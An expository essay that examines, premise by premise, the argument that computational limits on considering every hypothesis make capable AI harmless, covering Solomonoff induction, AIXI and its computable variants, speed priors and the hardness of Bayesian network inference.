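# Can a rational agent consider every hypothesis before it acts? Computational limits and the claim that they make AI harmless

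## The objection, premise by premise

Decision theory models an ideal agent that assigns a probability to each way the world might be, revises those probabilities as evidence comes in, and then takes the action whose results are best on average. The model sets no limit on how long the agent may think. Real reasoners have deadlines, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists have long argued over what counts as rational for someone who cannot think everything through.

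The argument matters to the debate over AI risk, the possibility that very capable AI systems will do harm on a large scale. Discussions of that risk often picture the system as a near-perfect reasoner in pursuit of some goal. An objector can turn the picture against itself, because a near-perfect reasoner would have far too much to consider. In five steps:

1. A rational agent may not ignore a hypothesis that is as simple as one it considers and fits the evidence as well.
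2. The number of such hypotheses grows exponentially with their length.
3. The agent must examine each of them separately.
4. So a rational agent cannot act in useful time.
5. An agent that is slow, or that skips hypotheses, is not capable enough to be dangerous.

The last step makes the argument a dilemma. A machine that obeys the rule in step 1 never acts, and one that breaks it acts faster only by being irrational. The objector supposes that such a machine would be too incompetent to threaten anyone.

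No author seems to have published the objection in exactly this form. The five steps are reconstructed from related arguments, the closest of which is one that *Complexity no Bar to AI* assembles in order to reject. The essay starts from the writer Ramez Naam's claim that making minds smarter gets disproportionately harder, and supplies the missing steps. The resulting argument is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces become unmanageable as they grow, so the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals, gains only slightly more from doing so, and changes little in the long run. That argument concerns the tasks an agent faces once it is at work, whereas the five-step objection places the same difficulty in the thinking that comes before any action.

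### Why simplicity leaves ties

A *hypothesis* in this argument is a description of how the world might be that is definite enough to assign probabilities to what the agent will observe. "The weather is changeable" is too vague, but "Each day is wet with probability 0.3, whatever the day before was like" qualifies because it gives a probability to any record of wet and dry days.

The *prior* is the probability an agent gives to a hypothesis before taking its evidence into account, and the *posterior* is the probability it gives afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them: multiply the prior by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the evidence, then rescale so that the results for all hypotheses add up to one. To judge an action $a$, the agent works out its *expected utility*,

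$$EU(a)=\sum_h P(h\mid e)\,U(a,h),$$

where $P(h\mid e)$ is the posterior of hypothesis $h$ given the evidence $e$, and $U(a,h)$ measures how good it would be to do $a$ if $h$ were true. The sum runs over every hypothesis. One neglected hypothesis can reverse the verdict if the action would be catastrophic in the world it describes, and premise 1 draws most of its appeal from that.

Bayes' rule leaves the priors open. In the theory behind this objection, simplicity fixes them. The *description length* of a hypothesis is the number of bits (zeros and ones) in the shortest program that states it in a fixed programming language. A hypothesis of length $L$ gets a prior weight of $2^{-L}$, so each further bit halves it. (Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, and AIXI, the idealised agent that Marcus Hutter built on it, weigh every computable hypothesis in this way, with no limit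 on their computing.)

Such a prior favours short hypotheses over long ones and has nothing to offer between two of the same length. For hypotheses $h_1$ and $h_2$, of lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(h_1\mid e)}{P(h_2\mid e)}=\frac{2^{-L_1}}{2^{-L_2}}\times\frac{P(e\mid h_1)}{P(e\mid h_2)}.$$

If two hypotheses are equally long and fit the evidence equally well, the length factor and the evidence factor are both one, so the hypotheses are tied. They stay tied until the agent observes something that was more probable under one hypothesis than the other.

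Suppose a safe has a four-digit combination. Before anyone touches the dial, "it opens at 4417" and "it opens at 9052" are about equally simple and fit the evidence equally well. There are 10,000 such hypotheses, and only a few, such as 0000, have shorter descriptions, because short descriptions are scarce. There are $2^{100}$ different strings of 100 bits but fewer than $2^{91}$ programs of 90 bits or less, so fewer than one string in 512 can have a description that saves ten bits or more. No string needs much more than 100 bits either, since a program can contain the string and an instruction to print it. The shortest descriptions of nearly all these strings are therefore about the same length, whatever programming language the agent uses. An agent that considers 4417 but not 9052 has preferred one to the other for no reason, which premise 1 forbids.

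### The count

There are $2^{100}$ strings of 100 bits, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$. A machine that checked $10^{18}$ hypotheses a second would need about 40,000 years to check them all. That rate is generous, because an exascale supercomputer performs about $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations a second, and testing a hypothesis takes more than one operation.

A million such machines, sharing the work, would finish in about two weeks. But twenty more bits would multiply the list by about a million and bring the time back to 40,000 years. Adding fifty bits instead, for a total of 150, would multiply the original list by about $10^{15}$, and a single machine would need more than three billion times the present age of the universe. Yet 150 bits is only about nineteen typed characters, and any useful hypothesis about how a city or a company works would be far longer. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers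 Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers mathematical proofs of 1,000 bits and writes that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer can check all the candidates.

Premise 2 is therefore close to plain arithmetic, with two qualifications. The figure $2^L$ is a ceiling on the number of hypotheses with description length $L$, because some strings are not valid programs and others make the same predictions as a shorter program. More importantly, premise 1 covers only hypotheses that fit the evidence as well as the ones under consideration, and evidence reduces their number. If each observed bit refutes half of the remaining candidates, sixty bits cut $2^{100}$ down to $2^{40}$, about a trillion, which the imaginary machine gets through in a microsecond. The objector will answer that finding out *which* trillion survive takes most of the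 computation, but that answer depends on premise 3.

### Whether a long list takes a long time

A long list makes a problem slow to solve only if no method avoids checking every item. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems need, calls a problem *tractable* if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, $n$. A method that takes $n^2$ steps meets this standard, but one that takes $2^n$ does not. Aaronson's example is arithmetic. The method children learn at school multiplies two $n$-digit numbers in about $n^2$ steps, while the fastest known method for the reverse task, splitting an $n$-digit number into its prime factors, takes roughly $2^{n^{1/3}}$. The boundary is an imperfect convention. Aaronson concedes that a method that took $1.00000001^n$ steps would be much faster in practice than one that took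 $n^{10000}$, although only the slower one counts as efficient.

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that are tractable in this sense. *NP* is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Checking a proposed group means going through 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly, but no known method of finding such a group is significantly faster than trying every possible one.

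A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so that a tractable method for it would give a tractable method for them all. Tens of thousands of problems are linked in this way, so either all of them have a tractable method or none does. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists. Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026, though Fortnow is confident that the two differ and, by Aaronson's account, essentially the whole field works on that assumption. "NP-hard" therefore means that no known tractable method solves every case, not that a computer has to try everything.

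Until recently, many computer scientists did rely on an assumption of that second kind, the exponential time hypothesis. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of on-off switches can be arranged to meet every condition on a list, where each condition is on the positions of three switches. According to the hypothesis, any method that always gets the answer right takes time that grows exponentially with the number of switches. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* paraphrases it as the idea that computers can solve some problems "only by trying nearly every possible answer", which is essentially premise 3. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (2026) already treats a new textbook's chapters on it as obsolete.

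The refutation is a reason not to infer a minimum effort from the size of a search space alone, but it gives the objector's opponents little more than that. OpenAI's algorithm takes time of about $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ for $n$ switches, which grows more slowly than an exponential but much faster than any fixed power of $n$. As Computational Complexity explains, the algorithm brings nothing new for some other famous NP-hard problems, and Fortnow does not expect it ever to beat the 3-SAT programs that engineers already use.

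Hardness theorems also fall short of establishing premise 3 because most of them are about the *worst case*, the hardest input of a given size, and a particular input may be much easier. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, is NP-hard. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes one large instance. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. The number of possible round trips has almost 99,000 digits, where $2^{100}$ has 31. By June researchers had established that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was within a hundredth of one per cent of the best. In May 2004, after the equivalent of some 85 years of processing on one computer, they had proved that it was the best, without checking all the other routes one at a time.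 Anyone who only needed a good route could have used Helsgaun's fourteen months earlier.

None of this refutes premise 3, but it shows that the premise depends on the kind of problem the agent faces. If the dial on the thirty-digit safe is silent, a burglar can only try whole combinations, and there are $10^{30}$ of them. If the dial clicks whenever a digit is right, the burglar can find the digits one at a time, in at most 300 tries. The number of hypotheses is the same for both safes. Premise 3 holds for an agent whose problems are like the silent safe, but the count in premise 2 doesn't show whether an agent's problems are of that kind.

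### Two claims that resemble it

People who doubt that AI will become dangerous make other arguments from computation, and two of them are easy to confuse with this one.

One claim is that machine intelligence is impossible, or at least that nobody can build it with current methods. *Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, discusses a 2024 version from Iris van Rooij and coauthors, who argue that achieving human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. On Gyges's unfriendly reading, they rely mainly on a count of the situations that could arise in a quarter of an hour of talk. The total comes to roughly $10^{270}$, too many for any learning system to cope with. Gyges answers that a phone's autocorrect also faces more possibilities than it could check between two keystrokes, and works because it does not check them. Almost all possible sentences are nonsense, and the sensible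 ones resemble each other.

The reasoning is close to premises 2 and 3, but the conclusion differs. Van Rooij and coauthors argue about whether a machine could acquire human-like abilities at all. The five-step objection allows that somebody might build a rational machine but holds that it would be too slow. A chatbot that converses well is therefore evidence against the impossibility claim but not against the first four steps of the objection. The objector can say that the chatbot skips hypotheses and so is not rational in the relevant sense. To conclude from this that the chatbot is safe, the objector needs premise 5.

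The other claim is that self-improvement has diminishing returns. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) gives several arguments against runaway growth in machine intelligence, though he predicts superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years. One argument is that the total gain from repeated self-improvement may be limited. For example, if a system's first redesign increases its intelligence by half, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the total gain is $\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\dots$ of its original intelligence. This sum never exceeds one, so the system never gets beyond double its original intelligence. This argument is about a sequence of machines over time, whereas the five-step objection is about a single decision by a single machine, so either could be right while the other is wrong. Even if returns do diminish, a system might stop improving at a level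 that is already dangerous.

Walsh treats computational complexity as a separate argument and states it more cautiously than the five-step objection does. Walsh argues that even exponential growth in computing performance cannot keep up with problems whose computing requirements grow faster than that, and that no growth will help with undecidable problems, which no program can answer correctly in every case. But Walsh adds that much of the theory concerns worst cases and that AI researchers use heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. Heuristics also have limits, so even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to solve some classes of problem. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, accepts that undecidable problems will stay undecidable but argues that a machine can qualify as superintelligent without solving them. Both Walsh and the reply leave room for a machine that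 fails at many problems and still outperforms people at the rest. Defending premise 5 requires ruling out such a machine or showing that it would be harmless.

### What would answer each premise

Premise 1 is a norm about what a rational agent may do, and only a philosophical argument can support or undermine it. An opponent might say that no norm can require an agent to do what it cannot, or that it is rational for a thinker with limited time to leave some hypotheses out. Premise 2 is the one to concede, subject to the corrections about redundant programs and the evidence.

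Whether premise 3 is true is a question for computer science. Proofs that Bayesian inference is NP-hard support it, at least for the worst case. Methods that handle many hypotheses in one operation, or that consider only a sample of them, count against it.

Step 4 follows from the first three only if the agent must finish weighing hypotheses before it acts. Without that requirement, the agent can stop early, as a driver in Sweden could have done in 2003. Whether it should stop is a question for decision theory, because thinking takes time and time has value. The robot in Daniel Dennett's fable gets this wrong and is still working through irrelevant consequences when a bomb goes off.

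Premise 5 is an empirical claim about how much an imperfect reasoner can do, so no theorem about hypotheses will settle it. The relevant comparison is with the people who would have to stop the machine, who are also slow and also consider almost none of the possible hypotheses.

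## Idealised agents that consider every computable hypothesis

Under Premise 1, an agent may not ignore a hypothesis that is as simple as one it considers. Ray Solomonoff worked out a method of prediction in the 1960s that satisfies this rule, and Marcus Hutter extended it in 2000 to an agent that acts. No computer can run either of them exactly, though not quite for the reasons the objector gives. Researchers have worked out how much computation several runnable versions would need.

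### Solomonoff's mixture

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol of a sequence from the symbols so far. The sequence can be anything an agent observes, written out in bits. The hypotheses are all the programs for a fixed universal computer $U$, which can imitate any other computer.

To see where the weights come from, imagine feeding $U$ a program made of coin flips. A particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Solomonoff's prior probability for a string $x$ is the chance that the output of such a random program begins with $x$:

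$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$. No program in the sum is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding one. The probability that a 1 comes next is the weight of the programs that print $x$ followed by a 1, divided by the weight of all programs that print $x$. Each program prints definite bits, but the method also covers hypotheses that only give probabilities, because the sum is equivalent to a mixture of all computable probability distributions.

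A toy version with five programs shows what happens to ties:

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 4/32 | 01010101… |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 01011111… |
| C | 5 bits | 1/32 | 01011000… |
| D | 5 bits | 1/32 | 01010000… |
| E | 5 bits | 1/32 | 00110011… |

Suppose the agent has seen 0101. Program E predicted a different sequence, so the agent discards it. Of the remaining programs, A and D predict that the next bit is 0 and have a combined weight of 5/32, while B and C predict a 1 and have a combined weight of 2/32. The agent therefore expects a 0 with probability 5/7. It doesn't have to choose between B and C, which are equally long and fit the data equally well, because it adds their weights together.

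If the next bit is a 0, the agent rules out both B and C. If it is a 1, only B and C remain, each with probability one half, and the bit after that rules out one of them. The number of programs that make a prediction matters as well as their length. The four five-bit programs have the same total weight as A, so if all four had predicted the opposite bit from A, the agent would have been undecided.

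The theory satisfies premise 1 because the mixture includes both hypotheses when two are tied. The theory does not require the agent to break the tie before making a prediction.

### How many mistakes the rivals cost

Suppose one of the programs, $\ell$ bits long, generates the sequence. The total weight of the surviving programs starts at one or less. When the agent predicts a bit wrongly, all the programs that made the same prediction are eliminated, and these held at least half of the surviving weight. The program that generates the sequence is never eliminated, so the total never falls below that program's weight, $2^{-\ell}$. The total can be halved at most $\ell$ times before it would fall below this level, so the agent makes at most $\ell$ wrong predictions, however long the sequence is.

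A true 100-bit program may have about $2^{100}$ competing programs of the same length, but together they cause at most 100 mistakes.

Solomonoff proved a more general result in 1978 for sequences that involve chance. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives it in this form, which holds up to an additive constant:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

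Here $\mu$ stands for the true probabilities, $x_{<t}$ for the bits before step $t$, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over the sequences that $\mu$ might produce, and $K(\mu)$ for the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$. The left side adds up the squared gap between the agent's probability and the true one over all future steps. If $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, the total is at most about 35. An infinite sum can stay that small only if the gaps shrink towards zero.

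The length of the true program, $K(\mu)$, appears in the bound because it determines the program's initial weight in the mixture, which is about $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The program's share must double about $K(\mu)$ times before it dominates the mixture, and it grows only when the mixture has predicted worse than the true program did. A related bound of Hutter's limits the number of errors. If a predictor that knew the true probabilities would make a million mistakes, and $K(\mu)$ is 100 bits, Solomonoff's method makes at most about 16,800 more.

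These results limit the number of mistakes but not the number of computing steps. Narrowing down an exponentially long list of hypotheses requires only a modest amount of evidence, but finding out which ones mispredict still requires running the programs.

The bounds also depend on the choice of computer, or equivalently of programming language. The same hypothesis may need a longer program in one language than in another, though the difference is never more than the length of a translator between the two. This does little harm to prediction, because changing the language changes the number of errors only by a constant, as Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. But it makes premise 1 less definite than it looks, because two hypotheses that are equally simple in one language may differ by many bits in another, and "as simple as" therefore has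 meaning only relative to a chosen language.

### AIXI

Solomonoff's method only watches. AIXI, Hutter's agent, also acts. In each cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and receives a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_k$. Its hypotheses are programs $q$ that take in the agent's actions and return percepts. If $m$ is the last cycle the agent cares about, its choice is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\big(r_k+\dots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=e_1\ldots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

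The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the total weight of all the programs that would output that series of percepts in response to that series of actions. This weight multiplies the reward the agent would collect in that future. The agent then works backwards from cycle $m$, summing over everything it might perceive and picking the best action at each point. It carries out the first action of the best plan and repeats the calculation after the next percept.

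Suppose the agent can try one combination per cycle on the safe with a four-digit combination. AIXI gives weight to every combination that might open it. The combinations 4417 and 9052 have practically the same value for opening the safe on the next try, so the agent can try either. It doesn't need to know the right combination before it starts, and each try gives it more information. AIXI needs no separate rule for this kind of exploration, because its formula values an action partly for what the agent can later do with the information.

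Hutter expected AIXI to be the best possible agent in a very broad sense. Leike and Hutter later showed how much this depends on the language used to write the hypotheses. For any computable behaviour, they constructed a language whose simplest hypotheses include a world where any departure from that behaviour brings zero reward for ever. An AIXI that uses this language keeps to the behaviour as long as the reward it expects from doing so isn't too close to zero. Since it never departs, it never finds out that the hypothesis is false. An agent with a bad prior may therefore avoid the observations that would correct it, whereas a predictor with the same prior would correct itself because its data arrive whatever it predicts. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory relative to the choice of language, though it may still serve as a standard for AI.

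The formula has no term for the time the agent spends thinking, and this omission matters to the five-step objection as much as what the formula contains. AIXI's environment does not change while the agent computes its next action. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) contrasts AIXI, whose ideal policy maximises expected reward without taking the agent's own computation into account, with agents that have a limited budget of work.

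### Why no computer can run it

Some programs run for ever without printing anything more, and no general method can tell these from programs that are merely slow. One can approximate $M(x)$ by running all the programs in rotation and adding the weight of each one that prints $x$. The total rises towards the right value, but a short program that has printed nothing so far might still print $x$, which would add a large weight. One can therefore never be sure how much is missing from the total.

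A quantity is *limit computable* if some program produces a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise it cannot guide practical research. The predictions of Solomonoff induction are limit computable, but AIXI as usually defined is not.

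One cause is ties between actions, not between hypotheses. Suppose the agent can only estimate what two actions are worth, and its estimates improve over time. If one action is better, the estimates will eventually separate. If the two are worth exactly the same, either will do, but the agent can wait for ever without learning whether they are equal or just very close.

The other cause arises when the agent plans for an unlimited future. Hutter's original definition of an action's value assumes that the world never ends, even though some programs in the mixture stop. This assumption makes the value even harder to compute.

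Both problems can be fixed. If the agent accepts any action whose value is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, it no longer has to detect exact ties. If it also uses a slightly different definition of value, it is limit computable, even with an infinite future. Leike and Hutter treat this as their main result. The agent is still not computable in the ordinary sense, at least for some choices of universal machine, so a program can converge on the right behaviour but cannot determine when it has reached it.

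They also prove that exact AIXI is uncomputable for every choice of machine. Suppose that some program did compute AIXI's actions. Then somebody could write a world that contains a copy of that program, gives no reward as long as the agent does what the copy does, and gives full reward forever after the agent first departs from it. AIXI predicts the results of its own actions well, so it would come to expect almost no reward from continuing to match the copy. But this world is one of AIXI's hypotheses and has a fixed weight, and in this world a departure brings full reward forever. At some point departing would look better than continuing, and AIXI would do something that the copy did not, which contradicts the assumption that the copy computes AIXI's actions.

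So step 4 of the objection is true of AIXI, and in a stronger form than the objector needs, since the agent would never finish deciding. This is because slow programs look just like stuck ones, which would still be true if every program ran at once on its own processor and the length of the list didn't matter.

### What the runnable versions cost

The count from premise 2 matters again once running time is limited. Leonid Levin's universal search is the simplest case. It applies to problems whose answers are quick to check, such as splitting a number into its prime factors. The search tries every program in phases. In phase $i$, it runs each program of length $\ell$ (up to $i$) for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps and checks any output. If nothing passes, the next phase doubles every allowance. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes a sequential version that an ordinary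 computer can execute. Like Solomonoff's mixture, the search treats programs of equal length equally, but here each of those programs uses up steps.

Suppose a program of 20 bits solves the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. It gets enough time in phase 30, when its allowance is $2^{10}$, or 1,024 steps. That phase takes at most $2^{30}$ steps, about a billion, and all the earlier phases together take at most the same number. A laptop would finish in seconds. If the shortest program that works has 100 bits and also takes 1,000 steps, the search doesn't give it enough time until phase 110, which may take $1.3\times10^{33}$ steps. At $10^{18}$ steps a second, that is about 40 million years.

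In general, Levin search takes about $2^{\ell}\times t$ steps to find a program of length $\ell$ and running time $t$. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, notes that people have used Levin search successfully when they handled it with care, but that many problems don't fit it. Forecasting doesn't, because nobody can check a forecast before the event. Hutter's own algorithm removes the factor of $2^{\ell}$. It solves any well-defined problem in at most about five times as long as the fastest method with a proof of its correctness and speed, plus a fixed number of extra steps to search through possible proofs. The bound on those extra steps grows exponentially with the length of the proof it needs, and exceeds $10^{300}$ for a proof of 1,000 bits.

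AIXI*tl* is Hutter's attempt to limit the computation AIXI uses. It considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps per decision. Each program is a complete procedure for choosing actions, not a hypothesis about the world, and it outputs a proposed action and an estimate of the reward it will obtain. In every cycle, AIXI*tl* runs all the programs and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. To prevent exaggerated estimates from winning, it admits only programs for which it has found a proof that they never overestimate their own value.

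Each decision takes about $t\times2^{l}$ steps. With $l=100$ and $t=1{,}000$, that is again 40 million years, but now for every action. Before its first action, the agent must also check whether each string up to some length $l_P$ is a valid proof, which takes about $l_P^2\times2^{l_P}$ steps. Hutter concedes that this one-off check will usually take much longer than all the decisions in any reasonable lifetime. By the programs' own proven estimates, AIXI*tl* does at least as well as any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. It may never use a program that acts well but lacks such a proof for its estimates.

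Hutter also considered the more obvious approach of truncating the mixture and planning by brute force over the remaining hypotheses. This takes $2^{l}$ times as much computation as brute-force planning in a single known world, which already works poorly. Hutter notes that a chess player that examines every line of play by brute force in reasonable time plays very weakly.

Later refinements have not removed the exponential growth in computation. Susumu Katayama's *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposes a variant that gives the agent one deadline for the whole decision instead of a time limit for each candidate program, so it can try more programs. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), this variant has the same problem, since a program that describes even a person's surroundings would be far too long.

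A different response is to change the weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* takes weight away from programs that are slow as well as from those that are long. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study his version and propose one of their own:

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,p\text{ prints }x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that program $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. If one 100-bit program needs a thousand steps and another needs a million, the faster one gets a thousand times the weight. The agent therefore has a reason to consider the faster one first, whereas simplicity alone would weight them equally.

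The drawback is that this prior assumes the world takes little time to compute. It gives all the sequences that no program can print within $t$ steps a combined weight of at most $1/t$. If the assumption holds, little accuracy is lost. Filan and colleagues prove an error bound only a logarithmic factor worse than Solomonoff's for data from a source whose probabilities some program can estimate in polynomial time (a fixed power of the length of the data). If such a source is deterministic, the number of mistakes grows with the logarithm of the length of the sequence.

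Unlike Solomonoff's prior, the speed prior is computable, but in general computing it is still extremely slow. The known method for Filan and colleagues' version takes doubly exponential time, and they prove that no method computes it in polynomial time. For sequences that some program generates in polynomial time, their version takes exponential time and Schmidhuber's takes polynomial time. Schmidhuber's may still be impractical in this case, because its running time is polynomial in the length of the data but includes a constant factor that grows exponentially with the length of the generating program, much as in Levin search.

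### A standard or a procedure

Critics conclude that the approach has little to do with any real reasoner. The count in premise 2 supports them, because a Solomonoff reasoner cut down enough to fit in a physical computer has almost no hypotheses left worth considering.

Defenders of these idealised agents often answer with an analogy to chess. In the 1830s Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power would play perfectly. Nobody could build that machine, but Shannon's description made clear what a chess program was supposed to approximate. On this view, Solomonoff made clear what a program that learns from evidence is supposed to approximate.

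The comparison makes Solomonoff's method look somewhat more practical than it is. Perfect chess needs a finite amount of computation, and a version of Shannon's search that looks only a couple of moves ahead can beat some beginners. Solomonoff's method needs an infinite amount, and shortening it in the same crude way produces nothing as useful. Programs that borrow from the theory, such as MC-AIXI, succeed by weighing a much narrower class of hypotheses more cleverly.

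But this leaves intact the defenders' main claim that the ideal is a standard for judging agents rather than a set of instructions. Leike and Hutter write that AIXI can only serve as an ideal. A navigator can judge a route by how much longer it is than the shortest one, without having to find the shortest one before setting off. The objector needs more than a standard, because step 4 concerns what an agent has to *do* before it acts, and the theory of AIXI contains no such requirement for agents with limited time. An objector who insists that only AIXI counts as rational can keep step 4, but then no machine anyone could build is rational in that sense, and the whole case for harmlessness rests on premise 5.

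The ideal agent's guarantees don't automatically hold, even in part, for an agent that only approximates it. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) considers an agent that plans with a learned approximation of the ideal mixture. Let $\eta$ be the approximation's average shortfall in bits over a training episode, and let $K$ be the length in bits of the program for the agent's actual world. The bound on the ideal mixture's error in that world is proportional to $K$, and using the approximation adds a term proportional to $\eta\,2^{K}$. If $K = 20$ and $\eta = 0.001$, then $\eta\,2^{K}$ is about 1,000. A further factor increases the added term if the agent takes actions that were rare in training.

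Suwandi also proves that errors of this exponential order can occur in infinitely many worlds, so the exponential term is not just a weakness of the method of proof. Such errors are possible because a predictor that is excellent on average can still be badly wrong in a world to which the mixture gives a weight of one in a million. The exponential that made exact calculation too slow can therefore also reduce accuracy, which matters for safety proposals that rely on a pessimistic version of the ideal agent. This is a worst case, however, because the penalty depends on how much the agent's observations have already revealed about which world it is in, and the extra error stays small on average over all worlds.

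Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that uses the ideal in this way, as a standard. The report places AIXI at the upper end of a scale of intelligence that measures an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. No computer can reach the top, but better and better systems can approach it. Genewein and colleagues agree with the critics that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains, and they concede that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

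Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model to predict text can be seen as approximating Solomonoff's mixture with limited resources. The model doesn't run through a list of programs when it makes a prediction, because it was already fitted to the data during training. The next step, following AIXI's formula, would be to add planning. They call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and point out that current models still have trouble with continual learning and robust planning.

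Their definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually every task, which is much less demanding than reasoning as AIXI would. They list computational complexity among the limits that would apply to such a system, though they have much the same reservation about worst cases as Walsh.

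## How hard Bayesian inference is, and what the hardness theorems say

Solomonoff's and Hutter's methods are slow because they consider every computable hypothesis. An agent that uses only one model of its surroundings has much less to compute, but it may still have more cases to weigh than it has time for. Since 1990, computer scientists have proved several theorems about how hard this is. These theorems are the best support for premise 3, the claim that the agent must examine each hypothesis separately, but they prove something narrower.

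### An update by hand

A *Bayesian network* is a model that divides the world into variables and records which of them depend directly on which. For example, in a network of four yes-or-no variables, an overnight frost makes icy roads and a burst pipe at the local school more likely, and either of these may close the school.

| Variable | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Frost | 0.2 |
| Ice | 0.7 after frost, otherwise 0.05 |
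| Burst pipe | 0.1 after frost, otherwise 0.01 |
| School closed | 0.9 with both ice and a burst pipe, 0.8 with only the pipe, 0.3 with only the ice, otherwise 0.01 |

The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of one number from each row. For example, the joint probability of frost, ice, no burst pipe and a closed school is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0378.

Suppose somebody hears that the school is closed and wonders whether there was a frost. Each combination of frost, ice and pipe counts as a hypothesis, because it gives a definite probability to the closure. There are eight. The four with frost contribute 0.0557 in total and the four without it contribute 0.0258, so the posterior probability of frost is 0.0557 / 0.0815, or about 68 per cent. In symbols, with $f$, $i$, $p$ and $s$ for the four variables,

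$$P(f\mid s)=\frac{\sum_{i,p}P(f)\,P(i\mid f)\,P(p\mid f)\,P(s\mid i,p)}{\sum_{f',i,p}P(f')\,P(i\mid f')\,P(p\mid f')\,P(s\mid i,p)}.$$

With $n$ unobserved yes-or-no variables, the sum in Bayes' rule has $2^n$ terms. A network of 100 such variables, each with at most two direct causes, can be described with at most 400 numbers. But its sum has $2^{100}$ terms, the same number that would take the imaginary machine described earlier 40,000 years to process.

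### Cooper's theorem

Gregory Cooper proved in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990) that exact updating is NP-hard. The proof encodes the switches and conditions of 3-SAT as a Bayesian network. Each switch becomes a variable that is on with probability one half, and each condition becomes a variable that is true exactly when its three switches meet it. A chain of further variables combines the conditions, and the last variable in the chain is true only if every condition holds.

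If 12 of the $2^n$ settings meet every condition, the last variable is true with probability $12/2^n$, and if none do, the probability is zero. Anyone who can compute that probability exactly can therefore tell whether the list has a solution and how many it has.

So if P and NP differ, no method gives the exact answer for every network in polynomial time. Every fast method fails on some networks, but different methods may fail on different ones. No single network is hard for every method, because a program could store that network's answer. The theorem doesn't show how many networks are hard or whether an agent is likely to meet any of them.

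### Settling for an approximate answer

A rough estimate of a probability is often enough, and some rough estimates take little computation. To estimate how often the school closes, one can simulate many mornings, drawing frost or no frost with the right probability, then ice, then the pipe, then the closure, and count the closures. About 26,500 simulated mornings are enough to get within one percentage point of the true probability with 99 per cent confidence. The same number would be enough for a network with a million variables, although each simulation would take longer.

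This method becomes inefficient when the evidence is improbable. To estimate the probability of frost *given* a closed school, the simulator has to discard every simulated morning on which the school stayed open. In the example about 8 per cent of the mornings remain, which is tolerable. But a long and detailed body of evidence may have a prior probability of one in a billion billion, and then almost every simulation is discarded.

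In *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard* (1993), Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that no cleverer method gets round the problem in all cases. Someone who always answers "one half" is never off by more than 0.5. Unless P equals NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller fixed error, even 0.49, for every network and every body of evidence. Randomised methods can't either, unless they can solve every problem in NP quickly, which hardly any complexity theorist expects. (The philosopher David Kinney uses this theorem in an argument about what rationality can require.)

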